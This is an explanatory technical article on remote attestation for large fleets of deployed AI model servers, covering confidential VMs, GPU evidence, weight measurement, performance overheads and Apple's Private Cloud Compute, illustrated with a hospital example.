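# Remote attestation and verification of large fleets of deployed AI model instances

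## What remote attestation proves and what a fleet adds

Remote attestation is a way for one computer to show another, over a network, what hardware it has and what software it is running. The first computer produces signed evidence about itself, and the second, or someone acting for it, compares that evidence with the expected values. A network operator can use attestation to keep compromised laptops off a network, and a manufacturer can use it to decide whether a device may receive a secret. Some companies that serve AI models now use it too, because their customers send data to machines they will never see.

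Suppose a hospital buys a service that uses a language model to summarise patients' records. The provider runs the model on 5,000 machines, one copy on each, in data centres it does not own. Each copy and the software that serves it form an instance, and the 5,000 instances form a fleet. The hospital has approved one version, which combines a particular set of weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model responds) with a particular serving program that does not store the records. When a nurse submits a record, a load balancer sends it to whichever machine is free.

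The hospital wants to know whether each machine runs the approved code and weights, whether the approved model behaves as certified, and whether there are any undeclared machines.

Remote attestation provides evidence about a machine's code and weights, but not about its behaviour. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) states that attestation certifies the installed software and does not guarantee what the device goes on to compute. A stronger technique, proof of execution, has the hardware sign a statement that a given function ran to completion on a given input and returned a given output. Even that would not show whether the output was a good summary for the hospital. Attestation also does not reveal undeclared machines, because evidence comes only from machines that somebody checks. If the company ran 5,040 machines but declared only 5,000, the hospital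 would receive the same 5,000 valid answers as it would if the other forty did not exist.

### The roles

The usual vocabulary comes from RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023). It is an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the Internet's technical standards. The document defines roles, and one party may hold several.

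Each of the 5,000 servers is an attester, which produces evidence about itself. The hospital's software is the relying party, because it acts on the outcome. The verifier appraises the evidence and issues a signed attestation result. An endorser, usually the chip maker, provides a signed endorsement that the attester's hardware measures and signs correctly. A reference value provider publishes the measurements that an approved version should produce, and the verifier compares the evidence with these. The verifier's owner decides which evidence passes, and the relying party's owner decides what a server that passes may do. For example, a hospital might let a server with outdated firmware summarise cafeteria menus but not handle patient records.

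### One exchange from start to finish

Measurement starts before anyone asks for it. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short string, often 32 or 48 bytes long, computed from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same string, changing one bit gives a quite different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A few dozen bytes can therefore identify hundreds of gigabytes of weights.

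As a server starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing control to it. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, start-up code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, which then measures the operating system kernel. No earlier layer exists to measure the read-only code, so the verifier has to take the endorser's word for it. That code is the root of trust for every layer above it.

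*Reference Interaction Models for Remote Attestation Procedures* (Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues, 2026) describes the following exchange. The verifier sends a challenge containing a nonce (a random number that nobody could practically guess), and may also specify which facts it wants. The server gathers the facts, combines them with the nonce and signs the result with its attestation key. This key must be stored where the measured software cannot access it, or a compromised server could sign a false description of itself. The server returns the signed evidence, sometimes with a log of start-up events that lets the verifier reconstruct how the hashes were produced.

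*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes appraisal as three checks: the signature is valid under the chip maker's certificates, the measurement matches a trusted reference, and the nonce is fresh.

The verifier checks the signature through a chain of certificates. A digital signature needs two keys, a private one that signs and a public one that anybody can use to check the signature. The verifier stores the chip maker's root public key. The matching private key signs a certificate for a lower key, perhaps through another layer or two, and the last certificate confirms the attestation key inside one particular server. The verifier follows the chain up to the root, so one stored key is enough to check every genuine chip of that make. This is convenient with 5,000 servers, but it also means that a valid chain does not show whose chip it is.

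A policy may accept any value in a set, or any version number in a range, rather than a single reference value. Both the old and new releases can then count as approved while the operator replaces one with the other.

If the checks succeed, the verifier signs a result, which may be a bare pass or a detailed list of findings, and the hospital's software applies the hospital's own rules to it. Birkholz and colleagues define trust as a choice and trustworthiness as a quality of the other system that can inform that choice. A pass therefore does not oblige the hospital to send anything. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) points out that a verifier has no effect on security if it only logs results that nobody reads. The hospital's software acts on the result by withholding the record until a pass arrives.

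### What the hardware protects

Start-up measurements would be of little use if the server's owner could later rewrite the program in memory. Much of the older research did not address this problem. *Remote Attestation* (Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm, 2020), a review of the literature up to that year, lists the absence of physical attackers among the field's common assumptions. The hospital cannot assume this, because the party it worries about may own the building that houses the server.

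The usual remedy is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area inside the processor and its memory. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines a TEE as an environment in which unauthorized parties cannot view or alter the data in use, or alter the running code. These parties may include the host's operating system, the hypervisor (the program that runs several virtual machines on one computer), the system administrators and the owner of the infrastructure. A TEE that protects a whole virtual machine is called a confidential virtual machine.

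The Confidential Computing Consortium adds that these properties let users trust the results of the computation. This is true only in the sense that the approved code ran without interference. The results can still be wrong, for example if the approved model confuses drug doses.

The protection has limits. The stated aim is to make an attack by the machine's owner not "economically or logically viable", and the definition does not cover long, invasive work on the chip itself, sabotage during manufacture, or denial of service. The protection also rests on the assumption that nobody can infer secrets from side channels such as power use or timing. The hospital therefore gets good protection against a curious administrator but much less against a government with a laboratory. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) similarly rates none of twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use as adequate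 against a highly capable, state-level operator.

### Where reference values come from

So far the hospital knows only that a server's hash matches a published hash. A server running a program that copies every record to a third party would also match if the company had published that program's hash. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a software hash is meaningful only when it is tied to something like an audit or a public copy of the software. It gives the example of a state compelling a cloud provider to install a compromised build, where an opaque hash would not help.

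A company that publishes its list of approved versions could still show one list to its auditor and another to the hospital. A transparency log prevents this by keeping a public, append-only record whose cryptographic structure exposes deleted or altered entries. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard terms. Whoever registers a signed statement in the log gets a receipt, which is a signed proof that the log contains the statement. Anyone can check the receipt offline. Equivocation is when a log operator gives conflicting proofs to different parties. If the hospital's verifier refused any reference value that came without a receipt, the company could not deploy a bad build without leaving a permanent record of it.

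Someone still has to check the entries in a log. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates four checks: that an entry is in the log, that the log has only ever grown, that all users see the same log, and that the entries themselves are sound. Software libraries handle the first three. The fourth needs a person or program that understands the entries and downloads every one, because an ordinary log cannot prove that a search returned all the matching entries. A log does not stop an issuer from entering false statements, but it makes the issuer accountable for them.

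### Freshness

A valid signature does not show when the server made it. A compromised server could replay evidence it saved before it was compromised, so every scheme needs a way to date the evidence. Birkholz and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

With a nonce, the verifier does the timekeeping. It accepts the evidence if

(time of appraisal − time the nonce went out) < threshold.

This dates the signature, though, and the measurement may be much older: a server that started three weeks ago can sign three-week-old hashes today. A verifier that is willing to believe the server's internal timing can count that age as well:

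(time of appraisal − time the nonce went out) + (time of signing − time of measurement) < threshold.

A server with a clock can sign a timestamp, which the verifier subtracts from its own time, allowing for some difference between the two clocks. This saves a round trip but requires a clock that the operator cannot set, and in many TEEs the only clock is outside the protected area.

With epoch identifiers, a distributor periodically broadcasts a new value to all participants, and each server includes the latest one in its evidence. Verifiers then don't have to store a separate nonce for each server, which matters when there are thousands. But the scheme relies on the distributor and on the network that carries its broadcasts. An attacker who can tamper with the identifiers can keep all participants in one epoch indefinitely. An attacker who can only delay them can get stale evidence accepted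 as fresh, even if the messages are protected against alteration, loss and reordering.

Under any of these schemes the server's state may change a moment after it signs. Freshness only limits how old the picture can be.

### Passports and background checks

The evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the passport model, the server sends its evidence to the verifier and gets back a signed result, which it keeps and presents to any relying party that asks, much as a citizen does with a passport. In the background-check model, the server gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result, as an employer might ask a former employer about an applicant.

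Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, which documents the AI company's encrypted model service, describes both. On machines with Intel processors, Intel's attestation service appraises the evidence and issues a token that stays valid for a few minutes. On machines with AMD processors, a program on the customer's premises sends the nonce and appraises the evidence itself, though it relies on NVIDIA to appraise evidence from the graphics processors. The program is both the relying party and the verifier, which RFC 9334 allows.

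Suppose 200 hospitals use the fleet, and each wants to check all 5,000 servers once an hour. Background checks would require 200 × 5,000 = 1,000,000 appraisals an hour. With passports that last five minutes, the verifier would appraise each server twelve times an hour, for a total of 60,000 appraisals regardless of the number of hospitals. A hospital might then act on a result that is nearly five minutes old, but it would never have to see the evidence behind it. Background checks give the relying party a fresh appraisal at its own request, but they show it details of the server's internals that the operator may prefer to keep private, and they require a reachable verifier for every check.

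### What changes with 5,000 machines

A single server has one make of processor and one set of reference values, but large fleets often mix hardware. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how Apple extended its AI service, which had run only on Apple chips, to servers in Google's data centres with Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics processors and Google's Titan security chip. The same service can then produce several correct measurements under several manufacturers' root keys, and the verifier needs a rule for each combination.

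The fleet also changes constantly. Operators restart instances and replace software in stages, and Apple deliberately recycles its shared inference software after a short time. During an update, 3,000 of the hospital's servers might run the new release and 2,000 the old one, both legitimately. Once the update is over, somebody has to withdraw the old reference value, or a server that missed the update will continue to pass. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one bad software push can make an entire fleet unsafe at once, whatever the quality of the hardware. If the operator has listed the bad release as approved, all 5,000 servers will pass. Wrongly failing healthy servers costs money. If one in a thousand fails by mistake, each round of checks takes five good machines out of service.

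A fleet also has more relying parties. The hospital, its patients, an insurer and a regulator may all depend on the same fleet, with different rules about what they will accept. Few of them can read a chip maker's certificates, so they delegate that to a verifier, and then someone has to check the verifier. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that the verifier first act as an attester and prove its own state to the relying party. According to Cohere, Intel offers something similar for its attestation service, where a customer can submit a token and receive proof that every component involved in issuing it ran unmodified code inside Intel's TEEs. This proof guards against a rogue operator of the service, but it doesn't help a hospital that doubts Intel's chips, because the proof comes from those chips.

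*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes another arrangement, in which the service verifies its own graphics processors and starts the model only if they pass. The service's attestation covers the checking program, so a user who accepts the service's measurement also accepts that program as the processors' verifier. Users don't have to appraise the processors separately, but somebody still has to read the checking program's code. Standards for dividing the work among several verifiers are unfinished. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)* page lists its document on the subject as a working draft, last revised on 30 October 2026.

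## Measuring one model server, from boot to weights

Each of the hospital's 5,000 servers has a main processor (CPU) from Intel or AMD, which runs the serving program, and one or more graphics processors (GPUs) from NVIDIA, which do almost all of the model's arithmetic. The CPU and the GPUs sign separate reports with different keys. The weights are ordinary files that the server reads from a disk or a network after it has started, when most of the measuring is over. The verifier has to connect the CPU report, the GPU reports and the weights, because a server with valid CPU and GPU reports can still be running the wrong model.

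### The CPU's report

The operator first starts a confidential virtual machine. Intel supports this with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD with Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP). In both, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host never holds, and it records what the virtual machine contained at launch.

Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, list the fields of Intel's report. Their document is a draft by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA. A 48-byte field called MRTD holds the measurement of the virtual machine's initial contents. Four registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, record what loads afterwards. Software cannot write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only extend them:

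new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ hash of the item about to load)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Each layer hashes the next and extends a register with the result. The final value depends on every item and the order of loading, so a malicious program that starts late cannot erase the record that it was loaded. The verifier recomputes the value from the start-up event log and checks that it matches the register's value.

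The verifier also has to reject any report whose debug bit is set, even if every measurement is correct. In debug mode the host can read the virtual machine's private memory, so an operator could load exactly the approved software and still read the patients' records.

AMD's report contains a measurement from launch but no registers like Intel's, so measurements of software that loads later have to go into another record, such as a virtual security chip inside the virtual machine. Both makers' reports leave 64 bytes for the virtual machine to fill in before the processor signs. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes people filling this space with a nonce, the hash of a key for an encrypted connection, or the hash of a longer document with further claims. A GPU's report and a list of weight files are too large to fit, but the virtual machine can commit to both by including a hash of them.

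On Intel machines, the virtual machine cannot sign the report itself. As Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) describe in *ENCLAVEX*, the virtual machine requests the report from Intel's TDX module and passes it to a quoting enclave, a small protected program elsewhere on the host. The quoting enclave signs the report with an attestation key that an Intel certificate covers. The signed report, which Intel calls a quote, then goes to the verifier.

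### The GPU's report

NVIDIA has published only an outline of how its GPUs' protection works. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed much of the rest on an H100 by adding logging to NVIDIA's open-source drivers and intercepting the closed parts.

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret identity key into each GPU. At start-up, the GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, then uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. A verifier program inside the confidential virtual machine then collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the certificates for its attestation key and identity, and the driver supplies the other three, up to NVIDIA's root. The verifier replaces the driver's copy of the root certificate with its own, because a compromised driver could supply a false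 root and a chain that matches it.

Next, the verifier checks with an online NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in the chain. A signature made with a stolen key is still mathematically valid, so only this check can detect the problem.

If the chain passes, the verifier requests the signed report. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the versions of the driver and the card's start-up firmware, which the verifier uses to download the matching reference manifests from NVIDIA. The verifier checks the manifests' signatures and compares the report's measurements with the permitted values. The GPU fails if any measurement doesn't match. If everything matches, the user can set the GPU to its ready state.

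The verifier downloads the manifests for the versions listed in the report. A genuine but outdated driver can therefore match its own manifest, so the hospital's policy needs to set a minimum version to exclude it. The manifests also cover only NVIDIA's components, and a GPU's measurements are the same whichever model it is about to run.

Passing these checks does not fully secure the connection between the driver and the GPU. Gu and colleagues found that its encryption covered the content of commands but left most of the surrounding data readable. A hostile host could follow which commands were in progress, and might reorder, repeat or drop some. They also scanned the GPU's control registers from the host. Confidential mode hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 still returned values, and NVIDIA has not documented what those registers do.

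### Why the CPU and GPU evidence must be tied together

Suppose the company keeps one genuine GPU in confidential mode in a back office, while the server sends its work to an unprotected GPU. When a challenge arrives, the server forwards it to the GPU in the office and gets back a genuine, fresh report. The CPU's and GPU's reports both pass, yet the patients' records go to a chip whose memory the operator can read. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, wrote that one challenge they had met was binding separate components together to prevent such relay and substitution attacks.

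A shared nonce does not solve this. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* has the virtual machine collect CPU, GPU and software evidence under one nonce, which shows that all of it responds to the same challenge, but the GPU in the back office could respond to that challenge too. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a stronger link, in which the virtual machine embeds the GPU's report in the free field of the Intel quote. Intel's signature then covers both reports, so replacing either one invalidates the signature.

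Even then, only software inside the virtual machine can confirm that the GPU in the report is the GPU that does the work. According to Gu and colleagues, the driver there agrees on a secret with the GPU and derives 44 keys from it to encrypt the traffic between them. The hospital needs the driver and checking program to attest the same GPU that they encrypt to, and it uses the CPU's measurements to confirm that both are the approved versions. Intel recommends composite evidence, which covers both chips, over evidence from the GPU alone because the GPU depends on the protected virtual machine to establish trust in it and manage the data it receives.

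The draft by Kostal and colleagues gives the verifier a standard way to report the outcome. The verifier can use an optional claim to report whether all the components are provably bound to each other, as "true", "false" or "unknown". The relying party is expected to release secrets only if every component passes and the binding holds. The draft also assumes that the hardware stays the same after setup. If an operator adds a GPU to a running machine, the old result no longer describes it, and the machine has to attest again.

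### From the container to the weights

The serving program usually comes in a container image, which packages it with the libraries it needs. The verifier can compare the image's hash, called its digest, with a reference value. But a measurement from start-up may not describe what runs later. Schambach and colleagues point out that administrators of Kubernetes, the software many operators use to manage containers, can normally open a command line inside a running confidential virtual machine. Their system adds a module to the operating system's kernel that hashes the running application and signs the result. The application gets its secrets only if the hash is correct.

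None of these measurements identifies the model. A general serving program such as vLLM can run hundreds of models, and a file path or name given at start-up determines which one it loads. The program's hash is the same for all of them. If the server downloads the weights later and nothing hashes them, the evidence will contain the same measurements for a substitute model as for the approved one.

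Engineers can close this hole in several ways. They can put the weights inside the measured image, which is simple but makes the image very large and requires a new one for every model. They can write the expected digest of the weights into the measured program or its settings, and have the program reject any file that doesn't match. Or the program can hash whatever it loads and add the digest to a run-time register, or to the document whose hash fills the 64 free bytes. The verifier can then see which weights the server loaded, as long as the measured program hashes them correctly.

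Encrypting the weights is a partial substitute for measuring them. In NVIDIA's flow, the model's owner encrypts the weights, and the virtual machine gets the key only after it passes attestation. This protects the approved weights from theft, but the server can still load a different, unencrypted model unless the serving program blocks it.

The model's output also depends on its tokenizer, configuration file and launch options. The tokenizer splits text into tokens, the numbered word fragments that a model reads and writes, and with the wrong tokenizer the right weights produce nonsense. The configuration file sets the model's structure and often its number format. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists logging by the application among the things that confidential computing does not prevent. The hospital approved a program that does not store records, so if a launch option can switch logging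 on, the evidence has to cover that option.

In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs estimate that a CPU can need several minutes to hash the weights of a 100 GB model. They propose hashing on the GPU with a Merkle tree. The program splits the weights into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one is left. With 1 MB blocks, a 100 GB model has 100,000 blocks and a tree of about 17 levels. If one block changes, the program has to recompute only that block's hash and the 17 or so above it.

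Spoczynski and Melara's method makes hashing faster, but on current hardware it does not produce hardware-signed evidence of the result. They expect TDX Connect, an Intel design for a direct protected link between a virtual machine and a GPU, to provide that evidence. They also warn that if the server hashes a file on the host's disk and then reads it again to load it, the host can swap the file in between. To prevent this, the server has to read the file into its protected memory, hash that copy, and load the same copy.

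### A quantised model in place of the approved one

Suppose the hospital approved a model with 120 billion 16-bit weights, which take up 240 GB. The company replaces it with a quantised version, in which each weight is rounded to 4 bits. This version needs about 60 GB, so it runs on fewer GPUs and costs less. Its summaries look much the same but may contain more mistakes. The company doesn't change the serving program, which can read both formats.

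The company could do this by swapping the files. Some serving programs can also quantise a model as they load it, so the company could leave the approved files on the disk and change only a launch option.

| Check | Company swaps the files | Company quantises while loading |
|---|---|---|
| CPU signature, certificates and nonce | Passes | Passes |
| Firmware, kernel and container image | Passes | Passes |
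| GPU certificates, revocation and firmware | Passes | Passes |
| Binding of CPU and GPU evidence | Passes | Passes |
| Tokenizer digest | Passes | Passes |
| Digest of configuration and launch options | Fails if these record the number format | Fails |
| Weight digest | **Fails** | Passes |

A hospital that checks evidence only up to the container image would accept both substitutions. If it also asked for weight digests, it would catch the swapped files but miss the quantisation during loading, which appears only in the launch options.

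A digest mismatch does not show what changed. The hospital would see the same failure if somebody had saved the approved weights in another file format, changed a single bit, or installed a different company's model. Legitimate changes also cause failures. Spoczynski and Melara note that every round of fine-tuning, quantisation or pruning requires a new measurement. If the hospital tests the 4-bit model and finds it good enough, it can add the new digest to its approved values.

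### What the protection costs

The checks themselves are quick. Schambach and colleagues timed 100 attestations of a confidential virtual machine with an H200 GPU, which took 1.16 seconds on average. A full remote check would take somewhat longer, because they ran the verifier on the same machine and skipped some checks that their software did not support. In a July 2026 post, NVIDIA says that attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and adds no delay to individual requests.

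Confidential mode slows model serving, but the published figures seem to conflict on how much. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that matrix multiplication, the bulk of a model's arithmetic, ran at 99.8 percent of normal speed on NVIDIA's B300. But when they served models with vLLM, most workloads lost 13 to 27 percent of their throughput, measured in tokens per second. NVIDIA's post reports a loss of only 1.0 to 7.5 percent, also on B300s.

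The arithmetic is fast because it happens inside the GPU, where a firewall keeps the host out and the chip does not have to encrypt every access to memory. The slowdown comes from copying data between the virtual machine and the GPU. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so every copy passes through an encrypted staging area. Yin and Wang found that sustained transfers fell from about 55 to 11 GB per second, that each small copy had a fixed setup delay of roughly 330 microseconds, and that copies that normally run in parallel had to queue. In one test, 1,138 small copies each took 1,357 microseconds longer than usual, which accounted for 1.54 seconds of the 1.56-second total slowdown.

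vLLM makes this worse by default. It prepares the next step while the results of the last one are still being copied, which saves time only if the copies can overlap. Yin and Wang turned this feature off with a single option, and throughput rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, against 4,522 without protection. That recovers 57 percent of the loss. They also wrote a patch of about 30 lines, which they credit with recovering up to 92 percent. Their figures support a smaller claim. The patch raised throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, against 6,020 without protection, so it reached 92 percent of normal speed but recovered only about half of the loss. They lost access to the machine before they could repeat the test.

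NVIDIA used SGLang, another serving program, with patches that already made such repairs. The patches take the copying of results off the critical path and let the GPU replay recorded batches of commands instead of receiving them one at a time. NVIDIA also tested a different model, so the patches may not explain the whole difference.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured both a large slowdown and near-normal speed on one B200 machine. With unmodified SGLang, a small model lost 34 to 39 percent of its speed in confidential mode. Patching SGLang cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched the unprotected speed. A larger model with the patches stayed within 1 percent of normal in most tests, though it lost 6.5 percent with one combination of long inputs and long outputs. They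 attribute the small model's slowdown to copying each step's tokens back to the CPU, because in confidential mode the server has to wait for every copy to finish. In a separate test with vLLM, they attribute the slowdown to the commands that the CPU sends to the GPU, each of which took about 12 microseconds longer. Yin and Wang also used vLLM, but they ruled out commands as the cause on their own machine and attributed the slowdown to the copies. In either case the delay comes from traffic between the CPU and GPU, and software can avoid much of it. A well-tuned server can nearly match unprotected speed, but an operator who simply switches on confidential mode should expect to lose much more.

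The hospital's workload is harder than some because it feeds in long records and gets back short summaries. When a model spans several GPUs, they exchange a lot of encrypted data while reading the input, and a short output leaves little time to offset that overhead. Asad and Grunseid measured a 12.6 percent loss for inputs of about 8,000 tokens and outputs of 256, though they warn that their setup exaggerates the penalty. To do the same work, the company would need about 556 more servers if the hospital's fleet lost 10 percent, and about 155 more if it lost 3 percent.

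Restarts are also slower. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 59 GiB model into a protected GPU with vLLM's standard loader. They cut this to 8.4 seconds with a loader that moves data over several protected channels at once.

### The network between GPUs

The largest models do not fit on one GPU. NVIDIA's servers join several GPUs with fast links called NVLink, which run through switch chips called NVSwitches. On a B300 machine, a program called the Fabric Manager runs on the host, under the operator's control. It sets up the switches before the customer's virtual machine starts and assigns each customer a group of one, two, four or eight GPUs.

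Yin and Wang found that this arrangement works but that a customer, or tenant, can attest only part of it. The tenant can check the CPU's evidence, each GPU's report, and the state of the links as seen from inside the virtual machine. It cannot check which Fabric Manager program ran, how the operator configured it, or the routing tables that determine where the switches may send data, so it has to trust the operator for the routing. Yin and Wang do not demonstrate an attack, and these machines encrypt NVLink traffic, which should leave a misdirected transfer unreadable.

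The previous generation avoided this problem by giving a tenant the whole machine. On servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs, NVIDIA places all eight GPUs and the four switches inside one tenant's protected environment, and attestation measures both the GPUs and the switches. NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption in this mode to make it faster. But a tenant who needs only two GPUs has to take all eight.

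The draft format for composite evidence does not cover the problem either. It assumes that no GPU passes on the secrets it receives or shares confidential data with other GPUs over links such as NVLink. Eight GPUs running one model have to share data this way. Kostal and colleagues kept the assumption in their July 2026 revision.

NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 joins a rack of processors into one machine. NVIDIA calls the platform the first rack-scale trusted execution environment, and the trade article *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* mentions encrypted links and hardware-level attestation. In June 2026, Nertney and Gilson called it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and NVSwitches as a single trusted system, and announced a talk on NVIDIA's solution. Evidence from the switches would close part of the gap. But none of these descriptions covers whether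 a tenant can verify the management software or the routing tables, so public evidence does not yet show that the gap is closed.

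## Attesting thousands of copies of the same service

The hospital can approve one list of reference values for all 5,000 servers, because servers that load the same image on the same firmware record the same measurements. The verifier then compares each server's evidence with that list. Details that differ between servers, such as the nonce, the chip's identity and the server's encryption key, are in fields separate from the measurements.

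The list determines which servers may receive a patient's record, but the hospital sends the record to the company's load balancer, which chooses the server. If 4,999 servers pass and one fails, the load balancer could still choose the one that failed.

Encryption closes this gap. Each server creates a key pair in its protected memory and puts the public key, or a hash of it, in its signed evidence. The hospital's software encrypts the record with the public key of a server that has passed, so no other server can read it. But the hospital then has to choose a server before the load balancer does, and the record waits if that server is busy. If the company instead gave all 5,000 servers the same private key, the load balancer could use any of them, but an attacker who extracted the key from one server could read the records sent to all of them.

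### Releasing the weights only to matching servers

A model's owner can use the same evidence to control which machines get the weights. NVIDIA describes how this works when the model runs on somebody else's hardware. The owner builds and signs a virtual machine image, encrypts the weights, and keeps the decryption key on its own premises with a policy on who may have it. The operator starts a confidential virtual machine from the image, and a verifier appraises its evidence. A key broker, the service that manages the key, then confirms the requester's identity and the verifier's result and sends the key over a secure channel. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory before it accepts any requests.

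One policy covers any number of servers, since each new server goes through the same sequence. Servers that fail attestation never obtain a readable copy of the model, so nobody has to find them and switch them off. But the model's owner writes the policy to protect the weights, so the hospital benefits only if the policy also enforces what the hospital cares about, such as a ban on storing records.

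OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, has turned this kind of key release into an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, a model builder signs the conditions under which a customer's machines may decrypt its weights. A workload that wants the key first requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. The evidence ties together the challenge, a measurement of the running workload and a transport key, so the broker can seal the decryption key to that one launch, and a second replica has to request its own challenge.

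The builder can also withdraw access later. A broker can refuse the next request for a key, but it can't remove the weights from a server that has already decrypted them. That server keeps them until it restarts, or until software inside the protected area deletes them on a schedule. A builder who wants withdrawal to work quickly therefore has to measure that software too.

OPAQUE reports running the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. In the public version, however, the quickstart runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process with made-up evidence, and the 91 test cases skip the GPU's cryptographic checks. Passing the tests shows that the protocol's logic works, but a builder still has to test the hardware separately. An attacker with a key stolen from a genuine chip would also get past the broker's checks until the chip maker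 revoked the key.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple built Private Cloud Compute (PCC) for AI requests that are too demanding for a user's iPhone, iPad or Mac. According to *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 account of the design, the company takes high-resolution images of each server's components during manufacture, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches a data centre, several Apple teams check it against independent records while an outside observer watches. Apple then issues a certificate for keys rooted in the server's Secure Enclave, the part of an Apple chip that protects sensitive data. A user's device sends no data to a server if it cannot validate the server's certificate.

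EY's *Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) includes Apple's description of how it certifies thousands of nodes at once. Apple signs the certificates in ceremonies that require staff from three separate teams. A toolkit runs five checks on every node and compares the node's measurements with the transparency log. A node that fails a check gets no certificate. The ceremony also includes a check that the offline signing hardware has issued no certificates on other occasions, since an insider could otherwise secretly certify an extra node.

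EY, an accounting firm, concluded that these controls were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. Its opinion covers only the provisioning of nodes, not the AI service or the physical security that three outside companies provide at some sites. EY intends the report only for Apple, members of Apple's research device programme and Apple's enterprise customers, so ordinary iPhone owners are not supposed to rely on it.

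A certificate shows that a node is genuine but not what software it runs. Apple publishes the measurements of all PCC code in an append-only log, and a device accepts only nodes whose attested measurements match a release in that log. Apple therefore cannot run a special build for one user without logging it publicly.

Apple logs each build's measurement before the public can inspect the software, and promises to publish the build within 90 days of logging it, or when the related software updates are released if that is sooner. Outsiders might therefore wait almost three months to examine a build that is already handling requests. They can then use the tools in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* to download the build, check the log's consistency and boot the release in a virtual machine on a Mac, though with demonstration models.

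Outside researchers can't easily trace a build of Apple's Private Cloud Compute back to its source code. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, point out that Apple releases only part of the source and that its builds are not reproducible, so outsiders cannot compile the source and get an identical program. Researchers have to study the machine code instead. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, conclude that Apple's release log makes it hard to replace a release silently but does not prove what an approved release does with user data.

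### Encrypting to a few nodes and hiding the sender

When an Apple device has a request, the load balancer offers it a set of nodes that are likely to be free. The device encrypts the request with a payload key, then encrypts that key separately to each node in the set that passes its checks. Any of those nodes can take the request, and the rest of the fleet cannot read it.

Suppose a fleet has 10,000 nodes and each request goes to a set of 40. If the load balancer spreads the work evenly, a compromised node can decrypt at most 40 ÷ 10,000, or 0.4 percent, of all requests.

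Even a small share of requests would be valuable to an attacker who could choose whose requests were in it. Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat the hardware protection of a few nodes, and it tries to prevent that attacker from steering a chosen person's requests to them. A relay run by another company hides the device's network address. To show that it may use the service, the device attaches a single-use token with a blind signature. The issuer signed the token without seeing it, so it cannot recognise it later. The load balancer sees nothing that identifies the user, so it cannot pick out a particular person's requests.

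An attacker who also controlled the load balancer could put the compromised node in every set. Apple says auditors can check the selection statistically. In the example, a node that should appear in 0.4 percent of the sets would stand out if it appeared in all of them. The audit works only if someone collects enough sets to notice.

Dittmar and colleagues tested part of this design by reverse-engineering the software on Apple's devices. They confirmed that the devices use the PCC protocol, but found that the tokens did not behave as documented. The researchers could reuse a single-use token between two and five times. Apple's servers also accepted tokens taken from a different Mac, although Apple's documentation describes a check that should have caught this. Each token also comes with a random value that links it to a longer-lived token on the same device, so anyone holding all three can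 tell which requests came from the same device. Apple supplies them together only to the node that processes the request. A compromised node could therefore group the requests it received by device, but the tokens would not reveal the owner's name.

Some jobs need more than one node. Apple's security guide has a chapter on nodes that validate other nodes' attestations for the user's device, according to the contents list reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents. The device then depends on the validating node to reject bad attestations.

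### Extending the fleet to Google's data centres

When Apple extended PCC to Google Cloud in June 2026, the fleet came to include servers Apple had not made, and a valid Intel certificate does not show whose chip it is. Apple therefore keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. A verifier with access to the ledger could reject a genuine chip that isn't listed, and an insider who added a machine would leave a permanent entry. Apple does not explain in its announcement who checks the ledger or how often.

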